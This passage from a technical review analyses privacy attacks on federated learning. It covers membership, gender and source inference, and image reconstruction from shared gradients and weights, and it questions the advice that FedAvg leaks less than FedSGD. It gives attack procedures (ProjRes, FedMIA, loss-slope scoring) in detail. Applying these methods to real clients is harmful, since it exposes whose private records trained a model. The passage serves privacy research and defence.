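and the division returns a useless blend unless only one of the inputs activates that output.

The gradient for each output of a layer always lies in the span of the inputs, meaning the set of all vectors made by scaling the inputs and adding them up. Suppose a layer takes three numbers and the batch contains the inputs $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. Their span is a plane, and the gradient for every output lies in it. With two outputs whose gradients point in different directions, the server can reconstruct the plane without knowing either input. The server then tests a candidate by measuring its distance from the plane. For $(1, 0, 1)$ the distance is zero. The candidate $(1, 1, 0)$ differs from the nearest point on the plane by $(2/3, 2/3, -2/3)$, so it was not in the batch.

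The vector $(1, 1, 2)$ would pass the test although it is only the sum of the two inputs. Such false positives are easy to construct in three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions a record is very unlikely to fall into the span by chance, as long as the span doesn't fill the space. In this example, a third independent input would make the span fill the space, and every candidate would pass.

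The word-list attack is a special case because an embedding layer is a linear layer whose input for each word has a single 1 in that word's position. The span therefore consists of the positions of the words in the batch.

*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* turns the general test into an attack called ProjRes. The server runs the candidate text through the model up to a trainable linear layer and records the vector that enters that layer. It projects this vector onto the span of the client's gradient for the layer, which gives the closest point in the span. It then adds up the absolute differences between the vector and its projection. If the total is below a small threshold, typically 0.01, the server classifies the text as a member. The server needs one gradient from one round, and it doesn't have to train an attack model or collect similar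 data.

Similar texts are much less of a problem here than for the cosine attack. The vectors inside BERT-Base pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.91 to 1 between them. But the projection of a non-member still differed from its vector by about 100 in total over 768 dimensions, or 0.13 per dimension, which is ten thousand times the threshold.

The experiments simulated 30 clients that sent gradients computed on batches of 16 texts. Only the models' adapters, small modules between the existing layers, were trainable. The table compares the AUC of ProjRes and the cosine attack on four datasets: CoLA (short example sentences), Yelp tips, SST (sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (full-length film reviews).

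| Model | CoLA: ProjRes / cosine | Yelp: ProjRes / cosine | SST: ProjRes / cosine | IMDB: ProjRes / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.000 / 0.745 | 0.894 / 0.582 | 1.000 / 0.665 | 0.807 / 0.627 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 / 0.641 | 0.880 / 0.558 | 1.000 / 0.709 | 0.819 / 0.526 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 / 0.450 | 0.940 / 0.539 | 1.000 / 0.567 | 0.731 / 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 / 0.464 | 0.933 / 0.518 | 1.000 / 0.584 | 0.867 / 0.466 |

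Each score comes from 100 members and 100 non-members. A perfect score is strong evidence of leakage, but even with no false positives among 100 non-members, the true FPR could still be as high as about 3%. On the Yelp tips, a fixed threshold of 0.01 gave 92% accuracy with no false positives, so the attack found 84% of the members. Raising the threshold to 0.05 raised the FPR to 16%.

The results are weaker on long texts because the test works only up to a certain number of vectors. A language model turns a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the layer as its own vector. The paper proves that a batch must have fewer vectors than the layer has inputs, and no more than it has outputs. The adapters on BERT-Base had 768 inputs and 384 outputs, so a batch of 16 could contain at most 24 tokens per text. On Qwen2.5-14B, with 2,560 outputs, the limit was 160.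 Padding makes this worse, because the software extends every text in a batch to the length of the longest one. The paper says this is why Yelp tips, which vary a lot in length, were harder than SST sentences, which are longer but more uniform.

The attack nevertheless survived batches that should have been far too large. On Qwen2.5-14B and the SST sentences, the AUC was 1.000 for batches of up to 64 with all five kinds of trainable module in the test. At 256 it was still between 0.947 and 0.992. At 1,024 it ranged from 0.637 for the smaller adapter to 0.963 for a layer with 5,120 outputs. (The scores for batches of 640 and 786 are identical to those for 384 and 512, so the values in between deserve some suspicion.)

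SST sentences average about 19 words, so 1,024 of them contain roughly 20,000 tokens, but the vectors have only 5,120 dimensions. The attack should have failed according to the paper's limit. One possible explanation is that a model trained to classify texts often computes its answer from a single token. The other tokens then have no effect on the loss in the last layers, so they add nothing to the gradient there. Each text would contribute one vector in those layers, and 1,024 vectors is well below 5,120. This would also fit the poor result for the smaller adapter, where many outputs are inactive at any given moment and can't contribute to the span. If this explanation is right, models that learn to predict every next token would be better protected at large batch sizes than the SST results suggest.

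ProjRes also requires the server to compute the same layer inputs as the client did. If the client uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the server's vectors will differ from the client's, and a member's vectors may no longer fall inside the span. In models that process text from left to right, texts with the same opening produce the same vectors for that opening, so the server can distinguish them only by later tokens.

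Sending only part of the gradient reduces leakage more here than it did in the experiments of Melis and colleagues. When BERT-Base clients sent only the largest 10% of the entries, the AUC on CoLA fell to 0.55 for batches of 16, and the model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. With a single text per batch, the AUC was still 0.954. The test relies on the gradient lying in the span of the inputs, and setting entries to zero moves it out of that span. The paper leaves attacks adapted to such defences for future work, and a server that made better use of the surviving entries might regain some of the lost AUC. FISGuard is a defence developed in response to ProjRes.

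The span argument can also apply when a client shares weights instead of a gradient. If everything below an adapter is frozen, the adapter's inputs stay the same throughout local training. After several plain gradient steps, the change in its weights is a linear combination of those inputs, so it still lies in their span. A FedAvg client would then expose its records in much the same way, until the tokens from all its batches filled the space. Adam's rescaling would push the change out of the span, so the choice of optimiser may matter more here than whether the client shares gradients or weights.

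### Patterns over many rounds

A server that sees the same client in several rounds can also track how a candidate record's score changes. In *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025) use a single number as the score for each round, the length of the candidate's gradient in the model's last layer. Training shortens the gradients of members more than those of non-members, and in their experiments the difference widened with each round.

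To learn what a member's sequence looks like, the server trains its own model, called a shadow model, alongside the federation on data that resembles the client's. The server knows which records it used for the shadow model, so it can collect sequences for known members and non-members. It fits a simple classifier to these sequences and applies it to the candidate's sequence on the real client's models.

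The experiments had three clients with 10,000 records each. In one task, the clients trained a model for 10 rounds to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection. In the other, they trained one for 20 rounds to classify shoppers by their purchases. The table compares the attack's AUC with that of an earlier attack that tracks the model's confidence in the correct answer.

| Attacker | Photos: gradient length | Photos: confidence | Purchases: gradient length | Purchases: confidence |
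|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Server that isolates the client | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Fellow client | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On the photographs, the honest-but-curious server identified 95% of the members, but it also misclassified about 17% of the non-members as members. On the purchase data, it misclassified about half of the non-members.

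Despite its name, the attack uses shared weights rather than shared gradients, so it is evidence about what weights leak. The clients trained for five local epochs with Adam and sent their weights, and the server computed the gradients itself by running the candidate through the models it received. The same is true of its predecessor by Nasr and colleagues, which also relied on shared weights. Its attack model combined gradients from all layers with the network's internal activations and loss, and needed some known members to learn from. Papers and surveys often call both attacks "gradient-based", which makes it easy to mistake them for evidence that sharing gradients is riskier than sharing weights.

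There is also a mathematical reason why gradient length performs so much like confidence. In a standard classifier, let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ the input to the last layer. The gradient of the last layer's weights has length

$$\|p - e_y\| \cdot \|h\| .$$

The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and a server can compute it from the model's output alone. The second factor adds only the size of the internal representation. The advantage of gradient length is that it also works for models that predict a number rather than class probabilities.

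A server can train an attack model on real shared gradients too, as Melis and colleagues did in 2018 to infer properties of a batch. Their attacker computed gradients on its own batches with and without a property, such as photos of a particular person, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. When half the photos in a batch showed the person, the AUC exceeded 0.8 for three of the five people tested. The attacker learns that someone appears in the batch but not which photo the client used, so this isn't membership inference. A server could adapt the method to infer membership by simulating batches with and without a candidate record and learning how the gradient changes, but it would have to repeat the work for every candidate.

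Repetition can also strengthen the alignment signal. In the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues, an average FedSGD client sent about 63 gradients, each computed on all 600 of its records. Suppose a member's cosine in one round is only one standard deviation above a non-member's, which gives an AUC of 0.76. If the errors were independent from round to round, averaging the 63 scores would widen the gap to about eight standard deviations, and the AUC would be practically 1. They are not independent, because the same 599 other records are in the batch every time. A non-member that closely resembles those records will score high in every round, and averaging can't correct that. Averaging helps most when the errors come from something that changes between rounds, such as random noise or a different selection of records.

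## How locally trained weights reveal that a record was used

A client that sends its weights gives the server a working model. The server can run the candidate record through this model and measure the loss, as often as it likes and without the client noticing. If the client trained on the record, the loss is often unusually low. An attacker could try the same attack on a finished model, but the client's model is a better target because the client has just trained it on its own records and averaging has not yet diluted their influence.

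### Why the loss on members falls further

One small gradient step on all $n$ of a client's records lowers the loss on record $j$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_j, g\rangle = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle u_j, u_i\rangle .$$

The sum includes the overlap of record $j$'s gradient with itself, $\|u_j\|^2$, only if the record is a member, so the loss on a member falls by an extra $\eta\|u_j\|^2/n$. The cosine attack tests for this same overlap in a shared gradient. After one step the extra fall is usually tiny, but every further step on the same records adds to it until the model fits the record and the record's gradient shrinks.

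The size of the effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case, where a linear model is trained with squared loss and a learning rate of 1, and the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that training on one record doesn't change the error on the others. If the client uses all its $n$ records in one batch, each epoch is one step, and that step multiplies the error on every member by $1 - 1/n$. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so after $E$ epochs the loss on a member is $(1 - 1/n)^{2E}$ times its initial value. The loss on a non-member doesn't change.

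| Local epochs | Fall in a member's loss, 100 records | Fall in a member's loss, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

Some records are harder to predict than others, so a server that looked only at the final loss could easily miss a 2% fall. It can detect the fall better by also measuring the record's loss under the global weights it sent out and taking the difference. This works less well in later rounds, because the global weights already partly reflect the client's earlier updates.

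With small batches, each record appears in one batch per epoch with a weight of $1/B$, so the calculation no longer depends on the size of the dataset. Small datasets still leak more in practice because real records share patterns. A model trained on many cat photos can lower its loss by learning what cats look like, which also lowers its loss on cat photos it has never seen. With ten photos, a large network can more easily fit each one individually, and little of what it learns carries over to new photos.

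Extra local epochs obscure the individual gradients, since the server can recover at best their sum. They don't interfere with measuring the loss, which depends only on the client's final weights, and those weights fit the client's records better after each epoch.

Repeated rounds have a similar effect. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, tracked the average loss on members and non-members and found that the gap widened significantly after about 60 rounds. Their proposed defence therefore has each client train only on records from some of its classes in each round, which limits how often each record is used.

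### Gradients the attacker computes for itself

A server that holds a client's weights can also compute the gradient for a candidate record. A small gradient norm is evidence that the client trained on that record. This kind of "gradient-based" attack therefore doesn't require the client to share gradients.

Some of the evidence Nasr and colleagues give for such attacks comes from outside federated learning. They downloaded image classifiers that others had trained and published, so there were no shared gradients to intercept, and they computed the gradients themselves. On a DenseNet, an attack using the model's outputs was right 67.7% of the time, and an attack using the gradients was right 74.3% of the time. On an AlexNet, the gradients raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 75.1%.

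Whether these gradients should add anything to the loss has been a matter of dispute. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived that the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so an attacker with the weights would do no better than one who can only query the model. The result rests on an assumption about where training ends up. It takes the probability of final weights $w$ to be proportional to

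$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\ell(w; z_i)\Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the training records and $c$ is a constant that measures how random the training is. Adding a candidate $z$ to the training set multiplies this expression by $\exp(-\ell(w; z)/c)$, so the loss on the candidate is the only thing about $w$ that the attacker needs.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that ordinary training doesn't produce this distribution, because it takes a finite number of fixed-size steps on random batches. Under a more realistic model of training, they find that the optimal score also depends on the candidate's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. This product estimates how much the record shifted the final weights, and an attacker can't compute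 it from the model's outputs. Weights can therefore reveal more than the loss does, and in simple settings an attack built on this score beat earlier ones. However, the analysis assumes that training has settled near a minimum, which usually isn't true of a FedAvg client that stops after one or two epochs, so it doesn't establish how much more the weights reveal in a federation.

### The server and a fellow client compared

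In Nasr and colleagues' federated experiments, four clients each trained for one epoch per round and sent their weights to the server. A passive server kept the weights from five rounds and fed its measurements from all five into one attack model. A passive client did the same with the global weights.

They also tested two attacks that interfere with training. In the gradient-ascent attack, the attacker changes the weights to raise the loss on the candidate record. The loss drops abruptly after the next round of training if a client has the record, and stays high otherwise. In the isolation attack, the server stops sending the target client the averaged model, so the client keeps training on its own weights and its records leave a stronger trace in them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

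| Model and data | Server, passive | Server, gradient ascent | Server, isolation | Server, both | Client, passive | Client, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, photos | 85.1 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| DenseNet, photos | 79.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Texas hospital records | 66.4 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Purchases | 72.4 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 82.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

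The active attacks were tested on only 100 members and 100 non-members, so a three-point gain in one row could be chance, but gradient ascent helped in every row. The gain from isolation is the most useful for understanding the mechanism. Averaging with other clients partly erases what a client's model has memorised, so isolating the client exposes more of it to the server.

Averaging also protects clients from each other. On AlexNet, a fellow client correctly inferred whether a record was used in training 89.0% of the time in a federation of two and 67.2% of the time in a federation of five.

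The passive server's figures depend on the attacker already knowing half of the target client's records and training its attack model on them. A real server would rarely know so much. This may matter less than it appears to, because a version of the attack without any known members scored at most about three points lower on centrally trained models. A bigger limitation is that the federated results are reported only as accuracy.

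### Confidence on a record over time

A much simpler measurement can work as well. In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) used only the probability that the client's model assigned to the correct label. They recorded this probability in several rounds and trained a small network to distinguish members' sequences from non-members'. Their attack was right 89.5% of the time on the AlexNet photo task and needed about 1 megabyte of memory, compared with about 1 gigabyte for the attack by Nasr and colleagues.

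It did worse on the purchase data, with 60.1% against 72.4%. Observing 30 rounds instead of five raised the 60.1% only to 62.3%. Self-computed gradients therefore seem to contain extra information on some tasks, as Suri and colleagues would expect, although the two attacks also differed in how many known members they learned from.

The AlexNet results depended heavily on how long training had gone on. Each attack observed five evenly spaced rounds, and its accuracy rose as the last of the five came later:

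| Last round observed | Attack by Nasr and colleagues | Confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| 50 | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| 250 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| 300 | 85.1% | 89.5% |

By round 300 the model classified 99% of its training photos correctly but only 36% of new ones. Zari and colleagues point out that a real operator might have stopped much earlier. The headline accuracies for both attacks therefore come from a badly overfitted model, and a federation that stopped after 25 rounds would have leaked far less.

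Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, removed the attack model as well. They fit a straight line to the model's confidence in the correct label and use its slope as the score. If $c_u$ is the confidence in round $u$, the slope after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{12}{t(t^2-1)}\sum_{u=1}^{t}\Big(u - \frac{t+1}{2}\Big)c_u .$$

If the model's confidence on a member rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the slope is 0.4 per round. For a non-member that goes from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, the slope is 0.1. An easy non-member that stays at 0.9 in every round has a slope of zero. A test of the final loss would wrongly flag that last record, and such errors ruin the loss attack at a low FPR. However, the slope also misses members that were easy from the start.

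In the main test, four clients trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 photos, with one local epoch per round. On the clients' own models, the slope attack had an AUC of 0.975 and a TPR of 54.4% at an FPR of 1%. An attack on the final loss had an AUC nearly as high, 0.903, but its TPR at the same FPR was only 5.1%. The slope attack needs some known non-members to set the threshold, but no known members. A version that uses more compute trains 16 reference models to estimate a record's slope with and without that record in the training data, which raised the TPR to 62.6%.

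Chang and colleagues also ran the slope attack on nine federations' global models, which a fellow client would see. The table lists the datasets by how well the model did on new data, from worst to best.

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | AUC | TPR at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 100% | 25% | 0.90 | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 100% | 34% | 0.95 | 49.6% |
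| Texas hospital records | 99% | 43% | 0.90 | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 100% | 72% | 0.69 | 9.8% |
| Retinal scans | 100% | 82% | 0.65 | 6.4% |
| Purchases | 99% | 90% | 0.58 | 2.8% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 100% | 91% | 0.57 | 4.8% |
| Kidney scans | 100% | 96% | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| Medical-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.9% |

Guessing gives a TPR of 2% here. All nine models fit their training data almost perfectly, but only those that did badly on new data leaked much. A low loss on a member reveals little about membership if the loss on non-members is just as low.

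The size of the local datasets mattered too. With ten clients training on CIFAR-10, cutting each client's share from a tenth of the images to an eightieth raised the TPR at 2% FPR from 8.6% to 54.5%. This also cut the total training data, so part of the rise may come from the global model generalising worse. With each client's share fixed at a hundredth of the images, increasing the number of clients from 10 to 100 lowered the TPR from 52.1% to 22.9%.

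Chang and colleagues also tested FedSGD, on CIFAR-10 with four clients and 2,000 rounds. The best TPR at an FPR of 1% was 5.3%, and they call the risk low. But they attacked only the global model and left out attacks on the shared gradients because those required too much computation. The model was also only 53.6% accurate on new images. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a server could learn from the gradients themselves.

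### FedMIA: the other clients as a baseline

*FedMIA* uses the other clients' updates to correct for how easy or typical a record is. It assumes that no two clients hold the same record.

1. In each round, the server computes a score for every client. One version of the attack uses the loss of the client's model on the candidate. The other uses the cosine between the client's update and the candidate's gradient at the global weights.
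2. The server takes the scores of all clients except the target, discards any that lie more than three standard deviations above their mean, and fits a normal distribution to the rest, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. This describes how a non-member would score.
3. The server calculates the probability that a non-member would score below the target's score $M_t$. For the cosine version this is $\Lambda_t = \Phi\big((M_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test is one-tailed, because only an unusually high cosine, or an unusually low loss, points to membership.
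4. The server averages $\Lambda_t$ over all rounds and classifies the candidate as a member if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a typical cat photo's cosines with the other clients' updates average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its cosine with the target's update is 0.34. The target's cosine is two standard deviations above the mean, so $\Lambda_t$ is 0.977. An unusual photo with an average of 0.10, the same standard deviation, and a cosine of 0.14 with the target's update gets the same $\Lambda_t$. A fixed threshold on the cosine would treat the two photos very differently.

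Averaging then reduces the noise. If the clients' data are alike, a non-member's $\Lambda_t$ averages about 0.5, while a member that typically scores one standard deviation above the others averages about 0.76. Over 300 rounds the difference becomes easy to see, unless the same chance resemblance to the target's data recurs in every round.

The filter in the second step has no effect in the paper's standard setting. With nine other clients, none can lie more than $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, standard deviations above the mean, so none can exceed the threshold of three. This does no harm as long as the clients' records are distinct.

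In the main experiments, ten clients trained for 300 rounds on CIFAR-100 or DermNet, a collection of skin disease photos. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. The attack that follows the loss over rounds is CS-MIA, an earlier method.

| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, DermNet | ResNet18, DermNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, single model | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
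| Cosine, single round | 7.3% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Loss over rounds | 25.3% | 16.8% | 22.8% | 32.2% |
| Cosine averaged over rounds | 54.7% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 19.9% |
| *FedMIA* with loss | 53.8% | 57.4% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| *FedMIA* with cosine | 67.0% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 31.8% |

Most of the improvement over a single model comes from using many rounds, and comparing with other clients adds more. In the last column, *FedMIA* with loss found over a third of the members at this strict threshold, although its AUC was only 0.64.

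The test may somewhat overstate the method's success, because most of its non-members were training images of other clients. When another client holds the candidate image, the target's score looks low next to that client's, so the server can easily rule the target out. Part of the measured success therefore comes from identifying which client holds an image (source inference), and images that no client had used would probably be harder to reject.

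The same problem is worse for non-IID data. As the clients' mixes of classes diverged, the TPR of the cosine version on AlexNet rose from 67.0% to 98.4%. But if a client has only a few classes, a server can reject most of the other clients' images from their labels alone, as the paper acknowledges. Chang and colleagues, however, found that the average risk on global models fell as the clients' data diverged.

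The paper reports that its attack works in two federated structures, FedAvg and an embedding-sharing scheme in which clients send learned prompts for an image generator. Neither structure is FedSGD. The strong results all come from the classification experiments with FedAvg. The attack was much weaker in the embedding-sharing scheme, with a TPR of at most 4.5% and an AUC of at most 0.62.

### The effect of more local epochs

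*FedMIA* also varied local training from one to nine epochs per round. The attack that follows the loss over rounds and the cosine version of *FedMIA* both found significantly more members as the number of epochs rose, while the plain averaged cosine hardly improved. This fits the mechanism, because after several epochs the client's model fits its records better, but its update no longer points in the direction of a gradient at the global weights. The cosine version of *FedMIA* still improved, which suggests that the update contains a membership signal that the server can detect after subtracting what all clients have in common.

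If the number of rounds stayed at 300, nine local epochs meant 2,700 passes over the data instead of 300. The experiment can't separate the effect of more training between messages from the effect of more training overall. Operators usually add local epochs to reduce the number of rounds, so the increase could be smaller in practice.

Federated distillation shows the mechanism more clearly because clients send neither weights nor gradients. Each client trains a private model on its own records, runs it on a shared public dataset and sends only the predictions. The server combines the clients' predictions, and each client then trains its model to match the result. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, studied a server that adds the candidate record to the public dataset. The client, unaware of the purpose, then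 returns its model's prediction for that record.

To judge whether the prediction is suspiciously confident, the server trains 32 reference models to imitate the client model's predictions on other public records. The reference models behave much like the client's model on records it has never seen, but they are less confident than it is on the records it was trained on. A large gap between the client model's prediction and theirs therefore suggests that the client trained on the record.

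The experiment used ten clients with CIFAR-10 photos and a method called DS-FL. The TPR at an FPR of 1% rose with the number of local epochs:

| Local epochs | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.10% |
| 4 | 14.64% |
| 6 | 15.43% |

Almost all of the increase came between two and four epochs, and the last step is small enough to be due to chance. The clients shared no gradients, so the increase can only come from what their models had memorised. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, the same attack on DS-FL found under 2% of the members, close to the 1% that guessing would find.

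The server in this experiment is only loosely honest-but-curious, since it follows the protocol but picks the public records to suit its attack. In FedAvg it wouldn't need to do this, because it already has the client's weights and can run any record through the model in private.

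## Experiments that compare FedSGD with FedAvg

The strongest attacks on shared gradients and the strongest attacks on shared weights were run on different models and datasets, so their scores can't be used to determine whether gradients or weights leak more. That would require training the same model with both FedSGD and FedAvg and attacking both kinds of update. A few groups have run similar experiments, but they mostly measured something other than membership.

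### Where the advice comes from

In the discussion section of their review, Pêra and colleagues give a recent version of the advice, telling people who build federated systems to focus on weight updates rather than gradients. They add that FedSGD "may be more vulnerable" to membership inference because its clients share raw gradients. They did not test this claim; their federated experiments attack only the finished model, from outside. The passage's only citation, to *CS-MIA* (Gu, Bai and Xu, 2022), is attached to the sentence before the claim, which describes what clients send under each algorithm.

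The attack in that paper follows a model's confidence on the candidate record from round to round. According to Pêra and colleagues, the attacker uses a dataset of its own to learn how the series for members and non-members differ, since confidence on members tends to rise faster. The measure of confidence is modified prediction entropy. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class, it equals

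$$-(1-p_y)\log p_y \;-\; \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \log(1-p_i).$$

Ordinary entropy ignores the correct label, so a confidently wrong prediction scores the same as a confidently right one. With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary entropy is 0.33 whichever class is correct. Modified entropy is 0.02 if the correct class has probability 0.9, which suggests the record is a member, and 4.1 if it has probability 0.1, which does not.

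The survey by Bai and colleagues also describes an active version of the attack, in which the attacker disturbs the model in one round. If the model then misclassifies the record but classifies it correctly again in later rounds, some client is probably training on it.

The attack in *CS-MIA* needs a model it can run on the record, which is what a FedAvg client sends, and it does not use a shared gradient. Its success is therefore not evidence that gradients leak more than weights. If anything, it is evidence that weights leak, since *FedMIA* later used the same kind of attack on FedAvg clients and found up to a third of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

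FedSGD's reputation may come from earlier research. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers first demonstrated membership inference in federated learning against FedSGD, with the word-list attack on embedding layers, and only later against FedAvg. Pêra and colleagues also report in their review that gradients tend to reveal more about membership than a model's layer outputs do, but the attacker computes these gradients itself.

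### Inferring a speaker's gender

In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning* (2021), Feng, Hashemi and colleagues used FedSGD and FedAvg to train models that recognise emotions in speech, then tried to infer each client's gender from a single update. The attack usually worked better under FedSGD, and they recommended FedAvg as a straightforward defence.

The experiments used three collections of acted speech, and each served in turn as the clients' private data. The attacker trained five models on the other two collections, with the same architecture and settings as the federation. This produced a large set of updates from speakers whose gender the attacker knew, which it used to train a neural network to predict gender from an update. The network's input was the gradient itself under FedSGD and a pseudo-gradient under FedAvg, which is the change in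 the weights divided by the learning rate and the number of local steps.

The experiments made 18 comparisons across six feature sets, which are different ways of turning speech into numbers. FedSGD leaked more than FedAvg in 15 of them. The table shows the attack's success rate averaged over the six feature sets. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Speech collection | FedSGD | FedAvg | Feature sets on which FedSGD leaked more |
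|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 88.3% | 87.2% | 5 of 6 |
| CREMA-D | 79.5% | 78.4% | 4 of 6 |
| MSP-Improv | 93.2% | 87.0% | 6 of 6 |

On two of the datasets, the average difference between FedSGD and FedAvg was about one percentage point. On one feature set the order clearly reversed, and the attack scored 73.9% against FedSGD and 82.0% against FedAvg. Choosing FedAvg for protection would still have revealed the client's gender most of the time.

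The comparison is good in one respect, because the two algorithms produced models of similar accuracy, but the FedAvg clients did very little local training. They made one pass over small collections of data in batches of 20. IEMOCAP, for example, supplied 2,943 recordings, which the experimenters divided among about 100 clients before setting aside a fifth for validation. That left each client with about 24 recordings, or two batches. Clients using the other collections had two or three batches each. The experiment therefore compares sharing the result of every step with sharing only the combined result of two or three steps, and it provides little evidence about clients that take hundreds.

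The learning rates also differed, at 0.1 for FedSGD and 0.0005 for FedAvg. With plain gradient steps, 200 rounds at those rates would have moved the FedAvg model roughly a hundredth as far as the FedSGD model, yet both learned the task about equally well. The FedAvg clients may have used an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients and so would alter the update whether or not any local steps were hidden. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference in leakage to averaging, which leaves less information in the weight change than in a raw gradient, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of averaging from any effect of the optimiser.

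FedSGD leaked much more than FedAvg when the attacker saw only the update to the model's second layer, and the gap was wider than with the whole update. On one MSP-Improv feature set, the attack was right 80.6% of the time under FedSGD and 52.9% under FedAvg. With only the first layer's update, the attack did about as well as with the whole update under both algorithms. FedAvg seems to have hidden what the deeper layers would have revealed, but this helps the client very little if the server also receives the first layer.

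Gender is also a poor proxy for membership. All of a client's recordings come from the same speaker, so averaging over them preserves the gender signal and may even strengthen it, but the trace of any one recording weakens as the client averages over more of them. An attack that infers gender can therefore succeed when one that infers membership fails, and hidden steps may affect the two attacks differently.

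### Reconstructing training images

Research on reconstruction attacks provides the clearest support for the advice. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, a 2022 study by Dimitrov and colleagues, explains why a FedAvg update is harder to turn back into images than a FedSGD gradient. The client computes most of its gradients at weights the server never sees. It also uses many batches, and the server doesn't know which images were in which batch or in what order they came. An attack that treats the whole weight change as one gradient ignores both the intermediate weights and the batches.

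Their attack instead simulates the client's full local training on guessed images and compares the resulting weights with the ones the client sent. It then adjusts the images to reduce the difference and repeats. Because the client uses the same images in every epoch, though in a different order, the attack also penalises guesses whose images differ from one epoch to the next. In one test on handwritten characters, each client trained for ten epochs on ten batches of five images. The attack recovered more than 45% of the images, while an earlier method recovered under 10%.

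Hiding 100 local steps from the attacker made reconstruction much harder but did not prevent it, and a better attack recovered much of the lost reconstruction quality. A membership attacker avoids most of this difficulty because they already have the candidate record. *FedMIA* notes that reconstruction relies on strong assumptions, such as small batches or few local epochs, while membership inference does not. Neither the reconstruction experiments nor the experiments on gender measured whether an attacker can tell members from non-members.

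### Source inference under both algorithms

Hu and colleagues provide the main evidence against the advice. They ran their source-inference attack under both FedSGD and FedAvg, simulating ten clients and 20 rounds of training with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01. In each run, the server tried to identify which client held each of 1,000 training records, 100 from each client. Under FedSGD, it first computed the clients' models from their gradients. Under both algorithms, it then picked the client whose model had the lowest loss on the record. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

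The first table gives the results when all clients had nearly the same mix of classes. Each figure is an average over five runs and refers to the round in which the attack worked best.

| Data | FedSGD | FedAvg, 1 local epoch | FedAvg, 5 local epochs | FedAvg, 10 local epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 17.6% | 16.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| Purchases | 15.7% | 15.6% | 21.9% | 28.2% |
| MNIST digits | 12.7% | 12.1% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
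| Synthetic | 19.1% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 18.9% |

With one local epoch, FedAvg leaked about as much as FedSGD on all four datasets. With more local epochs, it leaked about three times as much on the photos and nearly twice as much on the purchases, but leakage hardly changed on the digits and the synthetic data.

FedSGD and FedAvg may both have leaked almost nothing about the digits. An attacker guessing at random on 1,000 records would score within about a percentage point of 10% in a typical round, but its best score over 20 rounds would average almost 12%. A reported success rate of 12.1% is barely above that.

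The FedSGD model seems too accurate for the amount of training described. It reached 99.1% accuracy on new digits in a related run that also lasted 20 rounds. If each client had sent one gradient per round, as the algorithm in the paper specifies, the model would have taken only 20 small steps. McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% on the same kind of data. The paper also describes FedSGD as equivalent to one local epoch, so its clients may have made a full pass over their data in small batches before reporting. That would make the FedSGD column nearly a second copy of the one-epoch FedAvg column and explain why the two agree so well. The experiment would then mostly test the effect of extra local epochs and provide less evidence about a single true gradient.

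### Clients with different mixes of classes

Hu and colleagues repeated the test on non-IID data. They controlled the mix of classes with the parameter $\alpha$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. At $\alpha = 100$, the setting in the table above, all clients have similar mixes of classes, while at $\alpha = 0.1$ many clients have records from only one or two classes.

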